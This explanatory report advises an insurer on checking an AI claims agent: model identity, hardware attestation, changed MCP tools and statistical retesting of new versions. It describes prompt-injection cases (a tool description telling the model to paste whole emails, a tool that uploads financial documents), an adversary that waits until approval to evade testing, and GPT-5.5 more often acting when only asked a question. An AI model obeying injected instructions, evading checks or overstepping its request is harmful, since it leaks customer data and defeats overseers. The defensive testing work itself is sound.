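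A buyer may want to know about a hidden system prompt. The altered prompts that reached Grok's users in 2025 did not change the model's weights, so a test designed to ignore prompts could have missed them. AgentProv is better suited to checking whether a reseller supplies the named model, while B3IT or log probability tracking is better suited to checking whether anything has changed since approval.

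AgentProv is also weak against partial substitution. A host that answered half of its requests with GPT-4o and half with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini passed as GPT-4o. A host could also train a substitute to copy the real model's choices on the published scenarios. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the copy failed on scenarios it had not seen, so testers should keep some scenarios private.

### Hardware attestation

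All of these tests infer the model from its behaviour, while hardware attestation provides evidence from the computer that runs it. Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor whose memory the computer's operator can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the process. When the environment starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads (a short code that changes if the software does) and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one before sending any data. The main processor and the graphics processor each need their own attestation.

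Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* calls the signed result proof that the environment "is running the expected code", but that code doesn't necessarily include the model's weights. For example, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes checks on the graphics processor's driver and built-in software, which would be the same whichever model the processor ran.

Cai and colleagues describe how to cover the weights too. The serving program inside the environment hashes the weights and serves only those weights under the model's name. Outsiders have to be able to inspect this program, but the weights can stay secret. A customer who sees the same hash every day knows that the weights haven't changed, even if the model is closed, which no test on text can guarantee.

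*Attestable Audits* (2025) extends this by tying test results to a hash. In its design, an auditor loads encrypted tests into a trusted environment and the vendor loads its encrypted model, so neither has to show its material to the other. The hardware signs the result together with the model's identity. This could help settle the argument over GSA's undisclosed tests, because the agency could keep its tests secret and the vendor would get proof of which model failed them.

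Attestation slows the service down only a little. Cai and colleagues tested a Llama model that has 8 billion weights, with and without attestation. With 64 requests at a time, total output fell by about 3% and the wait for the first token rose by 16%. Output fell by 15% with one request at a time, but commercial hosts usually serve many customers at once. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that output fell by 4% to 8% on the same type of graphics processor. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the overhead approaches zero for larger models.

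Several companies already offer some form of attestation:

- **Cohere**, a Canadian AI developer, added it to its Model Vault service in September 2026, mainly so that customers could be sure Cohere can't read their data. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the serving software for independent auditors. Cohere's *verifying deployment* lists the serving software and its configuration among the things a customer can check.
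- **Tinfoil**, a hosting company, publishes a commitment to a particular set of weights, which the customer's software can check on every request. Tinfoil (2026) argues that ordinary attestation isn't enough to do this.
- **Phala** provides a report that covers its gateway, according to Phala's *Attestation*, so a customer should ask whether the model itself runs inside the measured environment.
- **io.net** provides a hash of the packaged software and signs each reply, as *Don’t Trust, Verify* explains.

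The customer still has to trust other companies. For Cohere's servers with AMD processors, the program that checks the evidence runs on the customer's side, but Cohere supplies it. For those with Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that chip makers have accepted weaker protection against physical attack to gain speed, so the customer also relies on the cloud company to guard the machines.

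The biggest limit of attestation is that a buyer can't use it unless the vendor offers it. *From Models to Services* concludes that attestation protects customers only from vendors who are willing to let them check. The insurer should therefore ask for it during contract negotiations and treat a refusal as one more reason to test the replies.

### Identical weights in a different product

Even perfect proof of which weights are running would not cover changes to the agent's system prompt, filters or memory. A host can also damage a model's output without changing its weights. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded Claude's replies for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified the problem, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

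The insurer can catch some of these changes by running the comparison on the whole agent. It would send the same test emails every week from a fresh account, so that stored memories don't affect the replies, and compare the replies with those it saved on approval day. This costs more than sending the letter "x". A difference wouldn't show which layer had changed, but it would give the insurer reason to ask the maker for an explanation and to rerun its security tests without waiting for the answer.

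Changes that don't affect the replies would still go undetected. If the company that supplies the policy-lookup tool started keeping a copy of every search, the agent's emails to customers would read as before.

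## Checking whether connected tools have changed

The insurer's agent looks up policies through a tool that another company runs. That company can change the tool while the model stays the same, so tests of model identity would not detect the change. A changed tool can return wrong policy details, request more customer data than before, or send that data somewhere new.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

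Under MCP, each tool belongs to a server. The server can be a program that the buyer installs on its own computers or a service that somebody else runs at a web address. The agent's software contains a client that communicates with the server. A policy lookup takes four steps:

1. The client sends a request called tools/list, and the server returns a definition of each tool it offers.
2. The agent's software gives these definitions to the model along with the customer's email. The model picks a tool and writes the input, such as a policy number.
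3. The client sends a request called tools/call with the tool's name and the input.
4. The server runs its code and returns an answer, which the software passes to the model.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool definition contains a name and an input format. It can also contain a plain-language description, an output format and annotations about the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The definition has no field for a version number.

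The description affects security because the model reads it when choosing a tool. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, points out that the protocol doesn't validate this text. If the supplier of the lookup tool adds a sentence telling the model to paste the customer's whole email into a notes field, the agent may send out more data than the insurer approved, even though the agent's maker has changed nothing.

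A reviewer can examine up to four parts of a tool, but each part can stay the same while something behind it changes.

| Part | What the reviewer learns | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | What the tool is supposed to do and what input it takes | What the server does with the input |
| Package version | Which release of a server the buyer installs | Other software that the package installs, online services it calls |
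| Server address | Which host receives the data | The code on that host |
| Code | How the server handles data | For a remote server, whether the host runs that code |

### MCP's approval gap

The MCP specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time. A server that supports change notices should send one when its list of tools changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. The specification doesn't require a client to ask for approval again when it gets a notice.

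The version of MCP released in July 2026 also lets a server specify how long clients can reuse a saved tool list, so a client may use an outdated list for a while. The sample tool call published with that release identifies the client by name and version ("my-app", 1.0) but the tool only by name ("search") (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. This helps if the call looks unusual, but an employee who sees the familiar lookup tool receive an ordinary policy number has no reason to refuse, even if something has changed on the server.

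The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Security Charter*, dated June 13, 2026, sets up a group to study this gap, among other problems. One of its questions is whether a change after approval should count as a new version, a reason for reapproval or a security event. The charter lists the item on change notices after approval as open, with nobody in charge of it. Shen and colleagues write that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so a client trusts a server based on its web address or its location on the computer.

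### The August 2026 registry census

Developers list MCP servers in a public registry. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the whole registry in August 2026. It contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. For each version, the registry stores a short description, the packages that users can install and the addresses of any remote servers.

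Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these fields, and 40.6% had made what Kraishan calls a silent change, in which the server keeps the same identifiers but its description or destination changes. MCP doesn't notify existing clients of these changes, but each came with a new version record, so a buyer could find it by comparing the records.

In 370 cases, or 4.2%, a remote server moved to a different host but kept its registry name. This is the most worrying change for the insurer, because its policy numbers could start going to a company it has never reviewed. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were "surely routine migrations", but neither the registry nor a client has a way to distinguish a migration from a takeover.

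Most of the other silent changes were rewritten descriptions, which occurred in about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change. A rewrite may only correct a spelling mistake or explain the same function more clearly, so the 40.6% does not measure danger. The percentages also exclude the 12,743 servers with a single version. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers had changed what they advertised and 1.7% had moved a remote server to another host.

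The census may also miss many important changes, because none of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition. A supplier can rewrite its tools' definitions, or the code behind them, without changing the registry entry.

Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Among servers with several versions, the odds of a serious finding were about three times as high for those with silent changes as for the rest. Kraishan suggests that careless development may explain both the silent changes and the weaknesses. Only 56% of a sample of 294 findings were correct, and one person labelled the sample, so agreement between reviewers is unknown. The scanner's errors affect the security findings but not the counts of changed entries.

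The scanner found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model, an attack that researchers often demonstrate. It could have missed disguised instructions, but obvious ones seem to be very rare in the registry.

### How often registry entries change

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Kraishan overstates this result in concluding that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed. Many buyers install a server long after its developer first published it, and early changes may just fix mistakes in a new listing.

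Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days, from April 30 to July 28, 2026. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, even when a new version number counted as a change, and 3.3% had a change to their description. Three quarters of the servers did not change during the study, while the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of all changes. These results are compatible with the census, which covered a longer period and calculated its rates only for servers with several versions.

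Extrapolating from the daily rate of change overestimates the share of servers that change in a month, because the same servers keep changing. On a typical day, about 1.47% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on servers regardless of their history, the share that changed within 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%. The measured share is a third of that.

New servers changed much more often than older ones. In one group that Bharti could follow throughout, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Buyers therefore have some reason to prefer a server that has been in the registry for a few months. But Bharti, like Kraishan, saw only registry entries, and a tool can change while its entry stays the same.

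### Signed definitions and fingerprints

A buyer can detect a rewritten definition by saving the approved one and comparing it with what the server returns later. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose building this into MCP. Their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) works as follows:

1. The supplier gives each definition a version number, lists the permissions the tool needs, and signs the whole definition with a private key.
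2. The client checks the signature with the supplier's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
3. If the version is newer than the approved one, the client asks for approval.
4. If the version is the same but the definition's hash has changed, the client records possible tampering and asks for approval again.
5. After approval, the client saves the version number, permissions and hash.

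The signature protects against an impostor who copies a trusted tool's name and description but doesn't have the supplier's key. ETDI requires suppliers to sign their tool definitions, clients to check the signatures, and somebody to distribute and protect the keys. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge these obstacles.

A buyer can fingerprint a tool by hashing its definition, without the supplier's help. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a program that sits between an agent and its tool servers, inspects every call and raises an alert when a tool's input format differs from a saved baseline. A fingerprint that also covers the tool's description would catch the new instruction to paste whole emails into the lookup tool's notes field.

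Harmless differences also change a fingerprint. When Bharti first compared saved hashes with current registry descriptions, 34 of 781 apparent changes were false alarms, because one program had removed extra spaces before hashing and the other had not. A buyer should put definitions into a standard format before hashing them, and keep the full text so that a reviewer can see what changed.

Neither fingerprints nor signatures cover the code that runs when the agent calls the tool. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a user approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that downloads pictures and changes the desktop background. Weeks later, the supplier or an intruder changes the server's code so that it also uploads documents containing financial keywords. The tool is still labeled version 1.0. If its definition stays the same, the fingerprint matches and the old signature remains valid.

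ETDI can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its underlying service accepts. Comparing hashes reveals changes to the contract, but the wallpaper tool could upload documents while its contract stayed the same. Bhatt and colleagues present ETDI as a defence against such attacks, but it works only if a change in behaviour also alters something the supplier has signed.

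### Comparing answers with those recorded at approval

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a tool's behaviour has changed. When the buyer approves a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 test inputs from the tool's input format, including extreme values and optional fields, and records the answers. Later, it sends the tool a secret random selection of the same inputs. It ignores specified fields that normally vary, such as timestamps, and scores the difference between each old and new answer from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

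ProbeID accepts the tool if the average distance is no greater than

s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m),

where s is how much the approved tool's answers varied when ProbeID repeated the same inputs, m is the number of test inputs and δ is the accepted chance of error. If the answers didn't vary and δ is 0.05, the limit is 0.24 with 32 inputs and 0.06 with 512. With a single input it is 1.36. No distance can exceed 1, so ProbeID would accept any answer at all.

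To see how much real tools change, Chen and colleagues tested 59 tools on 16 servers and repeated the same inputs 11 times over 11 weeks. They fixed the version of every server, yet seven tools changed:

- Three weather tools returned new weather information, as they should.
- A tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation gave slightly different answers after one day and completely different ones by day 55. Two other tools on the same server did not change.
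- Three tools changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. The servers accepted a wide range of versions of a library that checks inputs, and the new installation worded its error messages differently.

None of these changes was evidence of malice. The seven tools are 12% of the sample, but that rate may not hold for MCP tools in general because the researchers chose reputable or popular servers with read-only tools that needed no login. The count excludes three apparent changes that came from the researchers' own computer or test software.

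Chen and colleagues later applied one version of ProbeID's rule to the final set of answers, with at most 32 inputs per tool, and it refused only three of the seven tools. Three of the four it accepted had only one recorded input. The fourth tool's answers had varied so much from the start that the limit was too loose to refuse anything.

### Effect on an agent's work

Chen and colleagues also tested whether ProbeID protects an agent while it works. They gave an agent 16 tasks that used calculators, unit converters and scientific tools, then secretly replaced the tool servers with altered versions. The tool definitions stayed identical, so a fingerprint would not have detected the change.

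Without checks, the agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of the 16 tasks. With ProbeID using all its recorded inputs, that number fell to nine. Neither count changed in three repeated runs, and ProbeID never refused a genuine tool in them. The table shows one run of each setup. A "graded" comparison gives partial credit to answers that are mostly the same, while an "exact" one assigns a distance of 1 to any difference.

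| Comparison | Most test inputs per check | Tasks with a wrong value | Calls that returned a wrong value | Test calls in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 of 16 | 93 | 0 |
| Graded | 32 | 13 of 16 | 35 | 8,398 |
| Graded | 512 | 9 of 16 | 20 | 126,428 |
| Exact | 32 | 8 of 16 | 22 | 8,412 |

The formula explains why 32 inputs were too few for the graded comparison. The altered unit converters changed only one of several fields in an answer, so their average distance was 0.13 to 0.18, below the limit of 0.24 for 32 inputs but above the limit of 0.06 for 512. The exact comparison gave them distances of 0.65 to 0.88, well above both limits. The exact comparison seems better for tools that always give the same answer to the same question, but the researchers chose that setting after seeing earlier results, and a difference of one task is weak evidence.

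Two altered tools passed ProbeID's check no matter how many inputs it used. One calculates a property of a table of numbers that the agent must create first. ProbeID's test inputs named tables that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered tools returned the same error. The other converts several units at once. ProbeID could generate only seven different inputs for it, and none of them tested the altered conversions. A buyer could probably fix both problems by writing test inputs based on real work. For the insurer, these inputs would look up invented policies set up for testing.

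The benchmark scored every task as a success in every run, including runs in which the agent had used wrong numbers. An insurer that checked only whether its agent finished each reply could miss a faulty lookup tool in the same way.

### Changes that recorded answers can't reveal

A tool that is wrong only occasionally can stay under ProbeID's limit. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues altered tools to answer one input in 20 wrongly, which produces an average distance of at most about 0.05. The altered versions of 14 of 22 tools that ran locally passed, even when ProbeID used every recorded input. Stricter limits that the researchers devised afterwards caught more altered tools, but with the graded comparison they also rejected every legitimate update in the test that changed a tool's answers. ProbeID can detect a difference, but a person has to decide whether it is an attack, a fault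 or an improvement.

Tools that change records are harder to test because each test call has a real effect. The insurer can't check an email tool by sending hundreds of test messages to customers. Chen and colleagues tried ProbeID on a counter that adds to a running total with each call. ProbeID rejected even the genuine counter because the total had changed since approval. Starting a fresh copy for each test solved this, but the supplier has to provide such a copy, and the buyer has to trust that it behaves like the live service.

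Comparing answers also can't show that a tool was safe to begin with. If the supplier was already copying customer data when the insurer approved the tool, ProbeID would treat that version as the standard.

None of these methods detects a remote server that starts keeping a copy of every search while its definition, address and answers stay the same. They can also miss a tool that misbehaves for only one customer, or only when it receives a secret phrase. In these cases, the buyer has to rely on the supplier's contract and audit reports, or limit what the tool can receive and do.

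### What a buyer can do

**Pinning the whole installation**

Kraishan recommends recording the host address and the package's hash on first use, and alerting the user if either changes. The buyer should also pin the versions of all the libraries the package installs, because pinning only the server's version didn't prevent the changed error messages in Chen and colleagues' study. A pinned installation doesn't receive security fixes automatically, so somebody has to watch for them and approve each update.

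**Hosting the lookup server locally** means that its code changes only when the insurer installs an update. The insurer can also block connections that the server doesn't need, which would make it much harder for the tool to send copies of searches elsewhere. But an online service that the server depends on can still change. The tool that recommends Amazon documentation ran on the researchers' own computer, and its answers changed anyway, apparently because of the online service it queried.

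Organizations should keep an approved list that identifies each tool by its name, fingerprint and server address. A name alone is not enough because two MCP servers can offer tools with the same name, and registry names can disappear and return. Bharti counted 778 such disappearances and returns. In 43 of them, the entry had changed when it returned, though there was no evidence that any had changed owners.

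Since July 2026, MCP has required calls to remote servers to carry the tool's name in a header, a label outside the main message. A gateway can therefore block calls to unlisted tools without reading the rest of the message. It still has to compare fingerprints to detect whether a listed tool's definition has changed.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes an extension to MCP to control which servers an agent may use and which of their tools it may call. MCP's security group listed the proposal as a draft in June 2026, so buyers currently have to use their own gateway or rely on the agent's maker.

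When a tool's definition, address or package changes, the agent's software should block the tool until a security reviewer who can compare the old and new versions approves the change. Users, such as claims clerks, may start accepting approval prompts without reading them if they keep getting them.

The number of approvals may be manageable. If the insurer used 20 servers and they changed as often as the registry entries Bharti followed, about two would change in a month, often with no new description to read. Tool definitions may change more or less often than those entries.

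The insurer should check the fingerprints of all its tools, not just those that have changed before. Bharti tested a plan to rank servers by their number of past changes and recheck only the top 5%. The plan found about a fifth of the servers already in the registry that later changed their descriptions, and none of those that joined after the ranking.

If the agent's maker manages the connections, the insurer should ask the maker to run these checks and report any change. The two companies also need to agree on what happens while a tool is blocked. If the policy lookup tool is blocked, for example, claims staff could search for policies themselves until a reviewer approves the new version.

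## Testing a new version in the time available

When the agent's maker announces a new model, the insurer needs to find out whether the agent has become worse at answering claims emails or easier to trick. The insurer doesn't need to repeat its whole review, because the maker's encryption, staff access and contract haven't changed. These tests can fit into two to four weeks, within the 30 days of parallel access in GSA's drafts.

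*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that companies should treat model updates as security events, especially when the application has tools or private data. It also lists safety regression testing (checking for cases that the old version handled properly and the new one doesn't) as an open problem. No standard procedure seems to exist yet, but a buyer can build its own from published proposals and ordinary statistics.

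### A three-week retest

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| Before the release | Write the fixed tests and the decision rule |
| 1–3 | Run the fixed tests on both versions |
| 4–8 | Read the cases that changed, and try new attacks on both versions |
| 9–18 | Give the new version a small share of real emails |
| 19–21 | Apply the decision rule, then switch or stay |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed set of tests that represent the main tasks and past failures. The company reruns these tests whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes, and checks whether the answers still meet the same criteria, even if the wording differs. The insurer's set might contain 200 ordinary claims emails about invented policies and 300 emails that try to make the agent leak data. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set of tests for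 each update. New tests matter most for attacks, because a vendor may have trained its new model to resist the old ones.

The insurer should run both versions on the same days, with the same system prompt, tools and settings. In a small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in the vendor's infrastructure may be the cause, although chance could also explain a single failure. A buyer that compared the new version only with results saved months ago might blame the new model for a change that happened in between.

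The same trial found many formatting errors. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. Such errors can break the software that reads the output while barely affecting an average score.

Individual cases can also get worse even when the average score rises. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a way to predict these cases across six model updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence predicted them best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better on harder mathematics and code. No signal worked everywhere, so the insurer can't save time by rerunning only the tests on which the new model has low confidence.

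*RADE* measures the change between versions as

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)],

where g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the types of outcome that the old and new versions produce for request x, such as answering it or passing it to a person. The insurer can use "resisted" and "tricked" as the outcomes for its attack emails. Suppose the old version resists 294 of the 300 attacks and the new one resists 285. Twelve attacks have started to work and three have stopped working, so D is 15/300, or 5%.

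D counts improvements as well as regressions, so the insurer also has to check the direction of each change. If the two versions were equally resistant, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. Twelve regressions and three improvements would therefore give the insurer some reason to think the new version is easier to trick. D also doesn't count answers that become wrong while the type of outcome stays the same, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately.

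### How much a few hundred trials can show

If a version has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. A version that resists all 300 test attacks could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

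Comparing two versions takes many more trials. The approximate number needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
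| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |

With only 300 trials per version, the insurer would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. A retest of this size can detect that a version has become much worse, but it will usually miss a doubling in the rate of a rare failure.

Software can run 4,600 trials in a day or two, but writing enough different attacks is harder. Repeating one attack 300 times shows only how well that attack works. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, published by The Decoder, reports results from the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would have been 99%. Some scenarios apparently resisted almost every attack while others failed quickly,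 so a buyer learns more from testing many scenarios than from making many attempts at a few.

### Trying the new version on real emails

Before the new version answers any customers, the insurer can replay old emails through it. OpenAI does something similar before releases. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it took partly finished coding sessions from its own staff, had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each produce the next step, and used a monitoring program to flag bad behaviour. A simulator replaced tools that reached outside the codebase, so the replay could not damage anything. When a model was shown a real session and a replayed one, it identified the real one only 52.5% of the time, close to guessing.

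In the test, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4. For example, it more often took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all the problems were of low severity. The method checks only one step from a fixed starting point, so it can miss problems that build up over several of the new model's own actions. OpenAI also warns that its internal traffic differs from that of outside customers.

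After the replay, the insurer could send 5% of incoming emails to the new version and have staff read each reply before it goes out. If 500 emails arrive each day, the trial covers 250 in ten days. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary emails is about 1.2%. Few customers send attacks, so the trial provides almost no evidence about how well the new version resists them. It is useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a scanned form the new model can't read.

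### The decision rule and the way back

The insurer should decide in advance which results will block the switch, because people who have spent three weeks on a new version may be tempted to explain away a bad result. "Approve unless the new version is significantly worse" is a poor rule, since a small test seldom finds a significant difference. Requiring that none of 300 attacks succeed is safer, but a version with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to reject any version that leaks one customer's details to another where the old version did not, and to allow a few failures that are less serious if staff keep approving each reply.

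If a problem appears after the switch, the insurer needs to return to the old model, with the system prompt and tool settings it was tested with. It can do so only while the vendor still serves that model. A buyer that started a three-week test of Gemini 4 Carbon on its release day, November 10, would have finished on December 1, two weeks before Google was due to replace Gemini 4 Argon. After the replacement, requests for Argon would probably go to Carbon.

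The new model can also become unavailable. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. A buyer that had just moved to Fable 5 would have needed its previous model immediately. If the old version is gone, the buyer can only switch to another approved model or have staff do the work. Neither option can recall an email the agent has already sent.

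### How resistance to attack has changed between versions

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email telling it to forward other customers' files. Several vendors now publish how often these attacks succeed. The figures in the table come from the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Opus 4.7 and 4.8 figures are for single attempts with reasoning on and no extra safeguards. Rates can be compared only within a row.

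| Versions | Test | Attack success, older version | Attack success, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Known attacks through connected services | 35.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Known attacks through connected services | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Known attacks through connected services | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
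| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | Controlling a computer screen | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | Writing code | 2.34% | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | Browsing the web | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |

Resistance has generally improved, but not with every release. Opus 4.8 is the clearest exception. On tasks where the agent controls a screen, single attempts succeeded about 15 times as often against it as against Opus 4.7. With Anthropic's safeguards, they still succeeded 5.11% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.61% against Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, an attacker given 200 attempts at each of 14 test cases succeeded at least once in seven cases against Opus 4.8 and in one against Opus 4.7. Fourteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the coding results also got worse.

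Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.7 in the browsing test, but the result may overstate its resistance because professional testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then reused them on the other models. In coding, Anthropic considers Opus 4.8 a better compromise because it less often mistakes harmless content for an attack. That may suit many customers, but a buyer that had approved Opus 4.7 for its resistance would want to know about this tradeoff before switching. It would have had little time to find out, since the blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new model came only six weeks after the old one.

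The drop in GPT-5.5's score is harder to judge. OpenAI gives neither the number of attacks nor a margin of error, so a buyer can't tell how much of the drop was due to chance. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi argues that a test on which GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% was too easy to be realistic, and that OpenAI did not explain what the test measured.

Resistance to injections can also improve while another security behaviour gets worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model underlying both products as the company's most robust yet on an external injection benchmark. But Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of harmful computer tasks, compared with 93.75% for Opus 5. Mythos 5 also refused 85.71%, so a buyer would see a decline when switching from Opus 5 but not from Mythos 5.

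### What system cards can and can't replace

A system card is a vendor's document describing a model's tests and known risks. It is useful to a buyer mainly because it reports tests by much stronger attackers than the buyer could afford. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a week-long contest in which experts competed for prizes by attacking several models. In its standard form, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, found no successful coding attacks on Anthropic's latest models. After more training, it succeeded at least once in 57.5% of scenarios against Opus 4.8 with reasoning on and no safeguards. If the insurer's own attack software finds nothing, the software may be too weak.

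The insurer can therefore use a card to decide where to concentrate its tests, but it still has to run them, because the vendor has not tested the insurer's agent. Anthropic adds detectors for injected instructions to most of its own agent products by default, and the insurer would have to ask whether its agent has them. The injection tests for Fable 5.1 also include the fallback to Opus 4.8, so the results are for the two models combined.

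Coverage also varies. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 card covers only known attacks through connected services, while Anthropic tested four kinds of agent work against an attacker that adapts. Google described Gemini 3's improvements over earlier models but did not publish absolute success rates, according to another VentureBeat article.

Buyers can't easily compare scores from one card to the next. OpenAI dropped the connected-services test from the Astra card because recent models score too well on it, and cautions against comparing results across cards. Anthropic trained a new coding attacker for Opus 4.8, so results against it can't be compared with earlier ones. OpenAI's comparisons also use the latest versions of its older models, which may not be the versions a buyer approved.

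Developers sometimes publish test results late or have to correct them. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on June 26, 2026, but added detailed prompt-injection results only on August 3, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A buyer that began a four-week test when the card came out would have finished before seeing them. The new results mattered for agents because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat but 3.77% of those hidden in outside content. OpenAI also corrected the Astra card's health scores 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the tests.

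Even a very large test covers only the attackers who took part. In one trial, 6,000 injection attempts failed. The 3/n shortcut gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate of similar attempts, but no bound for a more skilled attacker. Willison (2026), commenting on the trial, still advises against using an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage.

### An adversary who waits for approval

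An attacker can also defeat a test by doing nothing until it is over, even if the model itself isn't deceptive. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculates how much harm this makes possible. For the insurer, the attacker might be an intruder at the company that runs the policy-lookup tool, who waits until the new version goes live before tampering with the tool's answers.

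The result rests on three assumptions:

- While the adversary waits, everything the tester can observe follows the same probabilities as in a system that nobody is attacking.
- The adversary can see when the tester issues the approval, and later results can't revoke it.
- The adversary keeps its access, and nobody inspects the agent's work after approval.

Under these conditions, the expected number of extra harmful events is at least

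H(v − p)(1 − γ),

where H is the number of tasks after approval, v and p are the rates of harmful events with and without the attack, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that an unattacked system passes the test. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 emails after approval, the attack works half the time, an unattacked agent never leaks, and the test passes at least 95% of unattacked systems. The expected number of leaks is then at least 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 475.

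In the proof, the attacked and unattacked systems look the same until approval, so any test must pass them equally often. After approval, each task adds v − p to the expected harm. The formula doesn't include the length of the test, so a longer test doesn't help if it passes unattacked systems as often as before. Singh calculates that ruling out a rise from 45% to 46% would take about 22,900 trials at his chosen error rates, and even a test that long wouldn't change the formula.

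Singh then tried the attack on a simulated banking agent running GPT-4.1 mini. All 48 test histories ended in approval. The agent continued from each history for four tasks, once with the attack and once without. It violated a security goal in 96 of the 192 attacked tasks and in none of the 191 completed tasks without an attack. Newer models would probably resist this attack better, which would lower v but not change the argument.

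The adversary may not need to see the approval directly. In another experiment, the language model controlling the attack received only a hint, correct 80% of the time, about whether the test was still running. Its average estimate of the chance that approval had passed was 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. This difference is no longer clear if all the undefined outcomes count against it. An insurer's approval would be easier to spot, because the new version would then start answering customers.

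The test is still valid evidence about the period it covers, but the buyer has to keep checking after approval and be able to withdraw that approval. Singh tested a monitor that permanently stops the agent once violations exceed an expected rate by too much. Over 24 tasks, average violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and current score. The monitor stopped 45 of 48 attacked runs and raised no false alarms in 48 unattacked ones.

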